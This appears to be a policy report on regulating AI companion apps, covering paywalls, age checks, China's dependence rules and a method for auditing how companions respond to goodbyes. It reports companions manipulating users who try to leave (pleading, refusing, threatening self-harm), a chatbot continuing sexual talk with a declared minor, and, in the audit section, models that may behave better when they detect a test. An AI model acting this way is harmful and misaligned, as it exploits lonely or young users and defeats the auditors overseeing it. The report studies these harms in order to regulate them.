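Oregon's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, avoids both gaps for minors. It covers rewards delivered "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", whether they are meant to reinforce behaviour or to maximise time spent. Daily coins and Paradot's relationship points would probably both count. Users who suffer a loss or other injury can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so operators have good reason to remove such rewards from minors' accounts.

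Neither text is likely to cover unplanned rewards, because both depend on purpose. A language model's replies vary, and a user who occasionally gets an unusually tender one is on something like a variable-ratio reward schedule. To apply either rule, the state or the user would have to show that the operator trained or instructed the model to give such replies only intermittently.

It is unclear how much these schedules increase companion use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that 14 of 65 people (22%) kept using a companion chatbot after the 21-day trial, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) for word games. If conversation alone is no more habit-forming than that, researchers should study the coins, cards and levels separately, since a ban could remove them without changing the conversation.

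### Three limits that look the same

A user who has run out of messages sees much the same screen whatever the reason for the limit. Limits differ in how they affect the operator's finances and in whether the user can pay to continue.

| Reason for the limit | Does payment lift it? | Evidence that would support the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs | Usually | The limit follows what the operator spends on messages, images or voice |
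| Protecting the user | No | The limit applies equally to people who pay |
| Selling more access | Yes | The operator chose the cut-off by testing what makes people buy |

In practice, operators have mixed motives for limiting use. An operator with a real computing bill still has to decide where to put the cut-off, and will presumably notice which position sells more subscriptions. Comparing price with cost does not show which motive explains the limit. Character.AI's computing came to roughly 58 cents a month per user, or about 6 cents per hour of chat if users averaged ten hours a month. An operator that charged a dollar for an extra hour would make a large margin on computing, but it would also have staff to pay and free users to support. A regulator that tried to judge the margin would end up setting prices.

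How operators sell access is easier to regulate. In the simplest case, a law could forbid operators from selling exemptions from any limit they present as protective. An operator that tells a child two hours is enough and then sells a third hour has shown that the limit was not about the child's wellbeing.

### Rules for the paywall

Legislators could bar operators from using the companion in sales. SB 1119 comes close for minors, because it shares Washington's clause against a companion soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The clause probably doesn't cover a companion that breaks off mid-confession while the app displays a price in neutral wording. It also doesn't clearly cover Replika's practice of showing the companion behind the subscription screen. A stronger rule would keep the companion's face, name and voice off every purchase screen and stop the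 companion from mentioning the limit. Operators could still charge users to recover computing costs, using a plain notice.

Under the California rule, a child can sue over financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000. A child who spent $800 at an AI companion's urging would have to rely on a public prosecutor, who could seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

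A second option is to ban the sale of extra time or messages to minors. SB 1119 partly does this, because a child cannot buy more time than the two-hour limit allows. But an operator could still charge the parent for a longer allowance, or give a child 20 free messages and sell more within the two hours, much as BIMOBIMO does. None of the state laws and bills described here expressly bans such sales. A full ban would push operators towards flat subscriptions that parents buy, or towards excluding minors because they bring in too little money.

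Rules could also require operators to let users finish an exchange before the paywall appears and to state their limits before a user's first conversation. The apps that Rauh and colleagues audited disclosed their charges much later than that. SB 1119 bans dark patterns only in the features and controls that it requires, such as the time settings, so it does not cover the design of subscription pages.

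Paid affection is harder to regulate. A law could stop operators from charging for warmth or intimacy, which add nothing to computing costs. But Paradot's promise of a "smarter, more emotionally aware" companion may partly describe a larger model that does cost more to run. A workable rule would let operators sell a better model, longer memory or more images, but forbid them from making the cheaper companion colder to sell the upgrade. An inspector could test this by sending the same messages from free and paid accounts.

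These protections apply almost entirely to minors. The Illinois bill would also cover adults, but none of the three features it would ban is a paywall. An operator may break general consumer law if it lies to adults about how limited a companion's time is, but it breaks none of the companion rules described here if it creates the limit itself and describes it accurately.

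## Age-gating

Nearly all the protections described so far apply only to minors, so operators have to decide which users to treat as minors. Lawmakers have to choose what obliges an operator to treat someone as a minor, and whether the minor then gets a plainer companion, one that a parent controls, or none. Even a total ban on companions for minors does little if operators may accept a user's stated age without checking it.

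### What triggers the duty

Suppose a 15-year-old opens an account using an adult's date of birth. Some weeks later, she tells her AI companion that she is dreading her tenth-grade exams. The table shows when each kind of law would start to protect her.

| Trigger | Example | When the duty starts for this user |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | California SB 243; Washington HB 2225 (House version) | When the operator in fact learns that she is a minor |
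| Reason to know | Oregon SB 1546 | When the operator has good grounds to think so, perhaps after the remark about exams |
| Duty to estimate age | Colorado; Georgia, within limits | When a reasonable check identifies her as a minor |
| Device signal | California AB 1043, combined with a law protecting known minors | When her phone reports her age range, if someone entered it truthfully |
| Off until the operator establishes adulthood | New York S9051B | At once |

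An actual-knowledge rule, which applies only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages. An operator that never checks can say that no employee knew a girl's age, even if she typed a strong clue to it into the app. Most of the twelve state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compared also apply when an operator has reason to know that a user is a minor, which makes this defence harder.

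All twelve laws require operators to detect users who express suicidal thoughts, so operators already need software that scans conversations. An operator would struggle to argue that this software can recognise a reference to self-harm but not a statement such as "I'm 15". Yet apps sometimes fail to act on such statements. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, quotes a user who told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage. The chatbot continued to use sexual language.

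Colorado and Georgia require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, even when nothing suggests that a user is a minor. Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. An app with no sexual content, but with companions that plead with users to stay, may therefore have to do little to estimate ages under Georgia's rule.

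California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, requires developers to request an age signal from the operating system or app store when a user downloads and launches an app, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). A developer that receives the signal is treated as having actual knowledge of the user's age range on every platform where the app runs, even if it wilfully ignores the signal. Laws that protect only users known to be minors will therefore cover many more minors once developers receive these signals.

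As enacted in 2025, the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It relies on the age someone enters when setting up the device and requires no proof. This makes the system cheap and fairly private, but only as accurate as that person's answer. A parent setting up a child's first phone has good reason to be truthful, while a 16-year-old setting up their own may not.

### New York's rule for users of unknown age

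New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), would protect the 15-year-old from her first message. Section 1801 allows an operator to provide the restricted features, such as claims of human emotion, only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. The law defines a covered minor as a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor, which on its own would be the weakest of the triggers. But an operator that knows nothing about a user has not made the required determination, so it must withhold the restricted features.

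| Situation | Free of actual knowledge that the user is a minor? | Has a permitted check found an adult? | Restricted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has not checked the user | Yes | No | Off |
| The user declares that they are 15 | No | No | Off |
| A check correctly identifies an adult | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| A check mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| The operator later learns that this user is 15 | No | Yes, wrongly | Off |

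The "actual knowledge" definition matters mainly after the age check. It protects an operator that used a proper method but got a wrong answer, until the operator learns the user's real age. A parent's complaint with proof of age would clearly end that protection. It is less clear whether a remark about age in a chat that no employee has read would also end it.

Section 1804 requires a determination of the user's "minor or adult status", which makes a more aggressive reading hard to sustain. An operator could argue that a covered minor is only a known minor, so "determining" that someone is not one just means confirming that it doesn't know their age.

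That section sets the standard for age checks until the attorney general's rules on age assurance take effect. The method must reasonably guard against circumvention. The operator may take the user's word only when the user claims to be a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. For example, an outside company could check a passport and tell the operator only that the user is an adult.

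After trying to determine a user's age, the operator must immediately delete the information it collected, unless another law requires otherwise. It can presumably keep the result, since it would otherwise have to repeat the check at every login. But deleting the rest leaves little evidence for settling a dispute with an adult whom the check rejected.

Operators in New York could probably rely on California's device signal to identify minors, but not to confirm that a user is an adult. If the signal is based on an unproven date of birth, it is little more than self-declaration, which New York does not accept from people claiming to be adults. Companies hoping to use one system nationwide may therefore need a second age check.

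### How operators check age

Self-declaration is the simplest method, and it identifies some minors, since many Character.AI users declared an age under 18. But a child can enter a false year of birth. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could "easily enter a fake age" on Character.AI, though it apparently wrote this guidance before the app's newer checks.

Behavioural inference software estimates users' ages from what they do in an app. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, it introduced a model that judged age partly by the type of character a user chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Inference requires no extra step from most users, but it works poorly for new users, who have done little to analyse. It may also mistake an adult who enjoys stories set in high schools for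 a teenager. Character.AI does not appear to have published its model's error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often it misjudges age.

In facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie and a program estimates their age using patterns learned from faces of known age. The program does not need to identify the person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024. The best average error on a large set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in the institute's 2014 evaluation. Programs have probably improved since, and the average error across all ages may differ from the error for teenagers. But even a small error can misclassify a user whose age is close to the limit.

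Suppose a facial age-estimation program's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.1 years and no tendency to guess too high or too low. It would estimate that about 30% of 16-year-olds are 18 or over. An operator can reduce this share by accepting only people whose estimated age is at least 25 and asking everyone else for another form of proof. Only about 1% of 16-year-olds would then pass the facial check, but the program would also ask 78% of 22-year-olds for other proof. Many young adults would have to show a document, so facial estimation protects their privacy less than it first appears to.

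An identity document gives an exact date of birth if it is genuine and belongs to the user. Comparing its photograph with a selfie is the usual way to check that it belongs to the user. Device signals vary more in reliability, because the age they pass on may be based on anything from a verified passport to a date that a child typed in.

| Method | A common way round it | Main privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
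| Self-declaration | Entering a false date | Low |
| Behavioural inference | Imitating adult users or borrowing an established account | Analysis of private conversations and habits |
| Facial estimation | Having an older person take the selfie, or using a fake image | Collection of a face scan, even if brief |
| Identity document | Borrowing or forging a document | A possible link between a legal name and intimate chats |
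| Device signal | Using an adult's device or setting up a new one with a false age | Disclosure of an age range to many apps |

Most of these checks establish who opened an account rather than who is using it now. In November 2025, the month of the ban, Character.AI's then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told an interviewer that he let his six-year-old daughter use the app on his account under supervision. An identity check would correctly show that the account holder is an adult. Continually estimating the user's age from their writing might detect the switch, but it would also require monitoring the adult's conversations.

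### What a 90% accurate classifier does

A hypothetical app has 1,000,000 users, 20% of them minors. Its classifier, a program that sorts users into minors and adults, is right 90% of the time for both groups.

| | Classified as minors | Classified as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minors | 180,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Actual adults | 80,000 | 720,000 | 800,000 |
| Total | 260,000 | 740,000 | 1,000,000 |

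The classifier misses 20,000 minors and wrongly flags 80,000 adults. That is only 10% of the adults, but they make up 31% of everyone flagged because the app has four times as many adults as minors. If minors were 5% of users instead, adults would make up 68% of those flagged, so the same classifier is a bigger nuisance on an app that few children use.

The harm from wrongly flagging an adult as a minor depends on how the operator treats flagged users. If they get shorter sessions and a companion that does not plead with them, many of the 80,000 adults may hardly mind. If the operator locks them out, they lose their companions unless they prove their age. Some will have no suitable document, and others will not want to connect their legal name to romantic role-play.

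An operator can use the classifier as a first filter and ask only flagged users for proof of age. In the example, it would request documents from at most 260,000 people instead of a million, but it would still miss the 20,000 minors the classifier failed to flag. A stricter classifier would catch some of them but also flag more adults. A law that requires only "reasonable" measures lets the operator choose the balance between missed minors and wrongly flagged adults. Regulators could set maximum rates for both errors and require operators to measure those rates on people whose ages they have confirmed.

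### A restricted version or a parent's permission

A restricted version lets a child keep using a chatbot without its riskier features. New York takes this approach, although its list of restricted features is broad enough to remove most of what distinguishes a companion from other chatbots. Restricting features also keeps the harm from misclassifying a user's age fairly low, because an adult who declines an age check can still ask for a recipe or help with an essay.

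Parental controls give families more choice. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill, in April 2026. It would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and push notifications, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The June 2026 version of California's AB 2023 would also have let parents disable access for children under 16.

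Ambrose calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but supports its emphasis on parents. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill imposes a single approach to raising children. A parent who trusts a 17-year-old to use a chatbot privately may reasonably not want to supervise the account. Some children also have good reasons to seek advice, for instance about abuse at home, without telling a parent.

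Parents also need to know that a companion app exists before they can control it. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in parenting and teenage communities on Reddit. Parents and teenagers mentioned general assistants at similar rates (22% and 20%), but parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as teenagers did. Of the posts that named any platform, 62% of teenagers' and 40% of parents' named Character.AI. The 40% figure rests on just 25 posts, and families who post on Reddit are not typical. But parents who post about AI are presumably paying more attention than most, so other parents may know even less about companion apps.

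Protective default settings, like those in California's SB 1119, address some of this because they protect children whose parents do nothing, which opt-in settings would not.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *GUARD Act* in the U.S. Senate in October 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require operators of AI companions to verify every user's age and bar anyone they classify as a minor, even if a parent consents.

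The amended text, which the Judiciary Committee reported on May 11, 2026, would work as follows:

- On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, operators would freeze every existing companion account.
- To restore an account, the user would have to be verified as an adult. New users would face the same check, and operators would repeat it periodically.
- Operators could use identity documents, age information held by a bank, operating-system or app-store information based on verified identification, or another commercially reasonable method.
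- A declared date of birth would not be enough on its own, and a child could not inherit adult status by sharing a parent's internet connection.
- Each violation could cost an operator up to $250,000.

California's device signal would not qualify under the bill's operating-system option if it passed on only an age someone typed in. The bill would also require operators to limit the data they collect for verification and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary, and would ban them from selling it. It would leave in place state laws that protect users at least as well, so New York's rules on features could still apply.

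The original bill would have required accounts and age checks for nearly every general chatbot. The amended bill requires them only for AI companions. These include chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by repeatedly expressing affection or engaging with a user's emotional disclosures. They also include persistent characters that present themselves as sentient, fictional or social beings.

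A general assistant could still fall under the first part if it responds warmly when people confide in it. Its operator might then verify every user's age, or offer minors a separate assistant that avoids emotional conversation. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties and privacy groups considered the bill's language too broad. The amendment partly addresses that complaint, but "emotional interaction" is still open to a lot of interpretation.

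The committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill, which will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

Senators hope to use the annual defence bill to pass some child-safety measures before then. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) identifies one such measure in a package of amendments to the Senate's version. It is another Hawley bill, with Senator Richard Durbin, and would make it easier for victims of child sexual abuse to sue platforms, but it is not an age gate. Another obstacle is disagreement between the chambers. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate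 committee has advanced four proposals on children's online safety that cover addictive design and chatbots, while the House has passed its own package, which several senators call "toothless".

### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI excluded minors from open-ended chat before any law required it. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the company announced the policy on October 29, 2025, and said it would take effect by November 25. Until then, users whom it identified as minors were limited to two hours of chat a day. After the ban, they could still read old conversations, make images and use "Stories", a more structured form of entertainment. Adults whom the software mistakenly flagged as minors could prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

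Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported immediate questions about how the company would verify ages. Those questions remain largely open. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the app's enforcement as weak and says false ages are easy to enter. It says that young people "anecdotally" still get in, citing the many who share their characters on TikTok. This is thin evidence about the ban, since some of those videos may come from adults or from before November 2025. Researchers could test the ban properly by opening accounts as minors and recording how long each one lasted.

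Young users' reactions varied. Futurism's *Big Changes* quoted self-described minors who were sad or angry, and one who blamed "my own fellow teenagers" for using the app badly enough to cause the ban. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user said an app had helped them manage their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". Such accounts cannot establish whether the app was really helping, but they do show that some teenagers experienced exclusion as a loss of support, which matters when an operator plans how to end access.

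Character.AI gave users about four weeks' notice and let minors keep their old chats. That was gentler than Replika's overnight change in 2023, though four weeks is short for someone who has talked to the same character every day for a year. No one seems to have published how many minors left Character.AI, switched to another app or stopped using companions. Without those figures, we can't tell from the ban whether excluding minors reduces harm or just moves it elsewhere. The company's bankruptcy makes a good follow-up study less likely.

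### Italy's action against Replika

Italy used data protection law to address Replika's lack of an age gate. In February 2023, its data protection regulator issued an order against Luka, the US company that operates the app. Replika's terms excluded children under 13 and required a parent's permission for other minors. Sign-up asked for a name, an email address and a gender, but did not check age. The app did not block users even when they said they were children.

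The regulator argued that Luka could not rely on a contract to justify processing children's data, because minors lack the capacity to make such a contract under Italian law. An operator that did not know which users were children therefore could not show that it was handling their data lawfully. This approach avoids the incentive that an actual-knowledge rule gives operators not to find out users' ages, because not knowing was part of the breach.

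In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not properly identified a legal basis for processing personal data and had no age check in February 2023. Luka had since added one, but the regulator said it was still deficient in several respects. The regulator also opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model behind Replika.

The case is a useful precedent for countries without a law on AI companions, because a regulator acted within existing powers and could stop the service's data processing before the investigation ended. But the fine came more than two years after the order, and data protection law did not set rules for what Luka's companion may say to a lonely 15-year-old.

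### Objections to age gates

The most immediate objection to age gates is that they keep children from useful tools. Ambrose argues that bans copied from social media policy cut children off from the benefits of chatbots without addressing specific risks. Some teenagers make a similar point. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* said that many use these apps "for comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments". Another user wanted sensible limits for younger people and no sexual material, rather than a complete ban.

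This is a good argument for giving teenagers a restricted version instead of excluding them, but a weaker one against age checks, because an operator must know which users are teenagers to give them a safer version. Some restricted versions would also lose the comfort that teenagers value, since a chatbot without warmth, memory or continuing characters may help with homework but not with loneliness.

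Children may also move to less careful apps. There are hundreds of others, and a small foreign operator is harder to sue than Character.AI. App stores could remove apps that ignore the law, but many companions also run on websites, and some people can run a model on their own computer. The number of children who would switch is hard to estimate. A determined 17-year-old will probably find another companion, while a younger child who stumbled on the first app may not look for a second. Restrictions that leave some form of chat available should push fewer children away than a ban would.

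Data collection is a stronger objection. An age check on a companion can connect someone's face or legal name to conversations about sex, illness or suicide. Operators can also go bankrupt, and when Character.AI did, state attorneys general intervened over who could buy its users' chats. Deleting age-check data immediately, as New York requires, reduces what a future buyer or thief could get, but users can't easily confirm the deletion. An outside verifier keeps the identity document away from the operator, but then the verifier becomes a target for theft.

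Ambrose prefers a "child flag" that a parent could switch on when setting up a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age. This is the least intrusive proposal described here, but it is voluntary, so it would miss children whose parents do not know about it or whose device once belonged to an adult. It would work best alongside a duty to act when a user's own messages show that they are a child. In the United States, courts must decide how far the Constitution lets governments demand age checks from adults.

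Finally, an age limit of 18 leaves out adults, including the young adults who use companions most. Under most of these laws, an operator could turn on a companion's pleas the day a user turns 18. Legislators can defend the limit by arguing that adults have a stronger right to choose, and that any age limit will treat some similar people differently.

That defence is convincing for romantic role-play, which many adults seek out. It is much weaker for a companion that ignores a goodbye or threatens self-harm when someone leaves, because few users ask for either. A rule against such replies could cover everyone, with an opt-in for adults like the one in the Illinois bill. Operators could then apply the basic protection without checking ages, and require documents and face scans only from adults who asked to switch it off.

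## Monitoring engagement and auditing companions

Rules on how a companion may treat its users are only useful if someone checks that operators follow them. "Monitoring" can mean that an operator watches its users for signs of dependence, or that a tester checks the companion for manipulation. China emphasises watching users, while California will require large operators to hire auditors. Watching users can help a particular person in trouble, but it requires software, and sometimes staff, to read intimate conversations. A tester can check the companion without reading real users' chats, but cannot tell from this which users are struggling.

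### China's rules on dependent users

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies published the final text of China's measures on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an article-by-article summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says they cover services that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Operators must not design these services to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They also have duties that depend on what they notice about a user.

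| What the operator notices | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Show a pop-up saying the content is AI-generated, and a reminder of usage time after every two hours of continuous use |
| Extreme emotions | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| A threat to life, such as suicidal intent, or a major loss of property | Intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
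| A request to leave | Stop promptly, without using further conversation to obstruct the exit |

The last duty is close to the goodbye rule that American legislators have not yet written. It protects adults as well as minors, whether or not the companion claims to have feelings. It would therefore seem to cover "No, you're not going" and "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", although a regulator would have to decide whether a single extra sentence counts as obstruction. To comply, an operator needs to recognise a goodbye but does not need to assess the user's state of mind.

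The duties towards dependent users are harder to apply, because operators seem free to decide how much dependence is excessive and research offers no clear threshold. The required response is also questionable, because the pop-up about AI-generated content goes to the users most attached to their companions, whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect such reminders to hurt. The usage-time reminder is less likely to hurt them.

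### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft measures in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) on December 27, 2025 and took comments until January 25. The draft covered any product that simulated human traits and interacted emotionally with people. The final measures apply only if the emotional interaction is ongoing, and they exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research where these do not involve such interaction. A customer service bot that apologises for a lost parcel is now clearly outside the rules, but a general assistant that someone confides in every night might still be covered.

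China's rule on reminders seems to have narrowed. Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) reports that the draft would have required operators to tell users at login, every two hours and whenever they showed signs of overdependence that they were dealing with an AI. According to Latham & Watkins, the final measures require the two-hourly reminder for users who already show such signs. If that reading is right, an operator that detects little dependence will have to send few reminders.

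The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation in some cases where a user seemed at risk of self-harm. Latham & Watkins mention intervention and a call to the emergency contact, but no handover to staff. The draft required users' explicit consent before an operator could train a model on their conversations, while the final rule requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information in them. This may make little difference for companions, because so much of what people tell them is sensitive, but operators can now argue about which parts are.

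The fines are low, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for an operator that refuses to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The authorities can also bar an operator from registering new users or order it to close the service. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it. For a commercial operator, losing its place in the app stores would be far worse than the fine.

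The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for classifying vulnerable groups by a single standard and propose considering users' mental condition. The evidence on who is at risk supports them, since among adults loneliness and isolation seem to indicate risk better than age does. But an operator can only learn about a user's mental condition by asking or by analysing what the user says, so a more accurate rule would also be more intrusive.

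### The privacy cost of watching users

An operator has to process every message to produce a reply, so an AI companion can never be as private as a paper diary. If the operator also monitors users for dependence, it makes a judgement about each user that it may store, show to staff or pass to someone else.

Without analysing conversations, software can record some signs of dependence, such as hours of use, late-night sessions and how soon a user returns after closing the app. These records reveal less about a person than the chats do, but they are also weaker evidence, because a night-shift worker and a distressed insomniac may produce the same pattern. An operator could also send users a short, optional monthly questionnaire based on the questions Kirk and colleagues used to spot early dependency.

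Detecting suicidal intent requires software to analyse what users write, and the errors can be serious. Suppose an app has 100,000 monthly users, of whom 100 are in real danger that month. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false. False alarms are tolerable if the app responds with a helpline number, but much worse if the operator telephones a parent, who may learn about a teenager's sexuality or a complaint about violence at home.

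California's SB 1119 handles this more carefully than the Chinese measures seem to. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026), an operator must act when it finds a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. It can connect the child directly to a crisis line or notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's. It can notify the parent only if this would not put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child. If the operator notifies a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Families may need these records as evidence in court, but the rule also means that the most painful conversations are among those the operator keeps longest.

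A dependence score is also commercially valuable, because users who cannot bear to lose their companions are likely to pay after a price rise. China's measures require encryption and access controls, let users delete their chat histories, and generally prohibit sharing conversations with third parties without explicit consent. These protections mainly target outsiders and do not clearly stop the operator's own sales team from using the score. SB 1119 limits the use of a child's personal information to purposes such as providing a requested service and protecting safety, which should exclude most sales uses, but it does not protect adults. A law that requires operators to look for dependence should also forbid them from using the results in pricing, advertising or notifications.

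China's approach carries a further risk because its measures cover political speech as well as emotional harm. Operators must prevent content that, for example, incites subversion or violates "socialist core values", and they must keep network logs as the law requires. A system that scans conversations for signs of despair can also be used to detect dissent. Democracies could adopt the exit rule without the other measures.

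Regulators can also monitor engagement without examining individual users. The safety assessments that Chinese operators file include the number of users, how long they use the service and their ages. A regulator elsewhere could ask for the share of users who chat for more than three hours a day, or the share of minors' sessions that run past midnight, and compare the figures before and after a design change. These figures would not show that anyone had been harmed, but they would help a regulator decide which products to test.

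### A repeatable goodbye test

The 2025 audit by De Freitas and colleagues provides a basic method for testing how companions treat users who try to leave. A regulator would need a more detailed version, so that another tester could repeat it and get comparable results:

1. The tester opens new accounts, some as adults and some as teenagers, on both free and paid plans.
2. The tester draws characters at random from the app's catalogue, giving popular ones a greater chance of selection, and records the app version and date.
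3. A language model plays the user from a written description, such as a lonely student or a busy parent, and chats for a set number of turns.
4. The simulated user says goodbye. Some goodbyes are plain ("I'm logging off now"), some give a reason ("mum's calling") and some announce a bigger change ("I think I should use this less").
5. The tester saves the reply and any notifications over the next two days. In some conversations the simulated user answers the reply and says goodbye again.
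6. Two people read each reply without knowing which app produced it, and independently code it using written definitions and examples.

Audits should vary the wording of the goodbye, because an operator could otherwise train its companion to respond politely to one known phrase. They should also treat bigger changes, such as deleting the account, as a separate category, since a companion that accepts "goodnight" may still plead with a user who wants to leave permanently.

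Coders also need to agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose two coders each label 26.5% of replies manipulative and agree on 94% of them. Labelling at random at those rates, they would still agree 61% of the time (0.265² + 0.735²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. In this example, kappa is (0.94 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.85, which researchers usually consider strong. A low kappa would mean that the definitions are too vague to use for enforcement.

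The test needs few staff. A coder who takes 30 seconds per reply would finish 1,200 replies in ten hours. Writing good definitions and checking that the simulated users behave plausibly would take longer.

### How much 200 goodbyes can show

The 2025 audit recorded manipulative replies to 53 of 200 goodbyes on Character.AI, or 26.5%. Another 200 goodbyes would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.265 × 0.735 ÷ 200), or 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so the true rate under the same test conditions is probably between 20% and 33%.

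That formula does not work when a test finds no cases, because it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead calculate the highest true rate at which a clean result would still be plausible. If a companion manipulated users at 1.5% of goodbyes, the chance of finding no cases in 200 goodbyes would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 1.5%. On an app with a million goodbyes a day, that could mean up to 15,000 manipulative replies a day.

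| Test result | Best estimate | Plausible true rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 53 of 200 | 26.5% | 20% to 33% |
| 212 of 800 | 26.5% | 23% to 30% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | Up to 1.5% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0% | Up to 0.1% |

Small tests are also poor at detecting improvement. Suppose an operator changes its model and the next audit finds 40 manipulative replies in 200, down from 53. The rate has fallen by 6.5 percentage points, but the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so chance could explain the fall. A regulator that wants to know whether an order worked should run a larger test.

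These calculations assume that each goodbye is an independent trial, which is rarely quite true. If a tester says goodbye ten times to each of 20 characters, a possessive character may produce ten bad replies while a cheerful one produces none. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between replies from the same character, 200 goodbyes carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the margin of error around 26.5% grows from 6 percentage points to almost 12. Saying goodbye once to each of 200 characters would be better than saying it repeatedly to a few.

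A legal limit should account for this uncertainty. If the limit were 5%, 53 manipulative replies in 200 would be a clear failure, while 14 (7%) would be a reason to test more. The law would also have to treat the worst replies separately, because a companion that threatens suicide in response to one goodbye in a thousand is unacceptable but would pass most rate tests.

### What a short test misses

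Testing a companion with a new account shows how it treats a stranger, but not how it treats someone who has talked to the same character for a year. Testers can keep accounts running for months or continue old conversations donated by volunteers. Both methods are slow, and neither shows why a companion behaves as it does. The operator's records can provide much of the missing information.

| What a short test misses | Records that would help |
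|---|---|
| Behaviour after months of stored memories | Replies to goodbyes sampled from long-running accounts, with identifying details removed |
| Different treatment of different users | The rules and data that the software uses to personalise replies, offers and notifications |
| Millions of characters written by users | Usage figures for each character, complaints and moderation decisions |
| Better behaviour towards suspected testers | Records of which model and instructions each account received |
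| Whether the operator knew about a tactic | Training targets, internal messages and results of retention experiments |

Operators could recognise test accounts fairly easily, since these are new, send messages at regular intervals and may come from a data centre. A language model may also behave better when a conversation looks like a test. Auditors can reduce both problems by using ordinary phones and human testers for part of the sample, then comparing the results with replies to real users.

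Retention experiments are probably the most useful records. Typically, an operator randomly assigns half its users to a new version of a feature, such as a different style of farewell, and leaves the other half with the old one. It then compares minutes of use, return visits and purchases over the following days or weeks. Researchers used the same method to show that curiosity hooks delay users' departure, but operators' experiments involve far more people and real relationships.

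An operator that adopted clingy farewells after an experiment showed they brought more users back would struggle to claim that the behaviour was accidental. Such evidence would matter under Washington's ban on statements "designed" to discourage breaks, and in California, where intentional violations carry higher penalties. It would also help honest operators show that they had tried a manipulative feature, found it harmful and removed it. However, a duty to disclose experiments could lead operators to stop running them. A law could discourage this by requiring an experiment before any major change to farewells, notifications or paywalls.

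### What benchmarks can add

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Liao and colleagues' stress test showed large differences between models, so an operator's choice of model matters. But its overall score mixes manipulation with unrelated harms, and a model with a low failure rate could still make it hard for people to leave. EUDAIMONIA tests for engagement hooks more directly, but its exception for companions that users request makes it less useful for companion apps.

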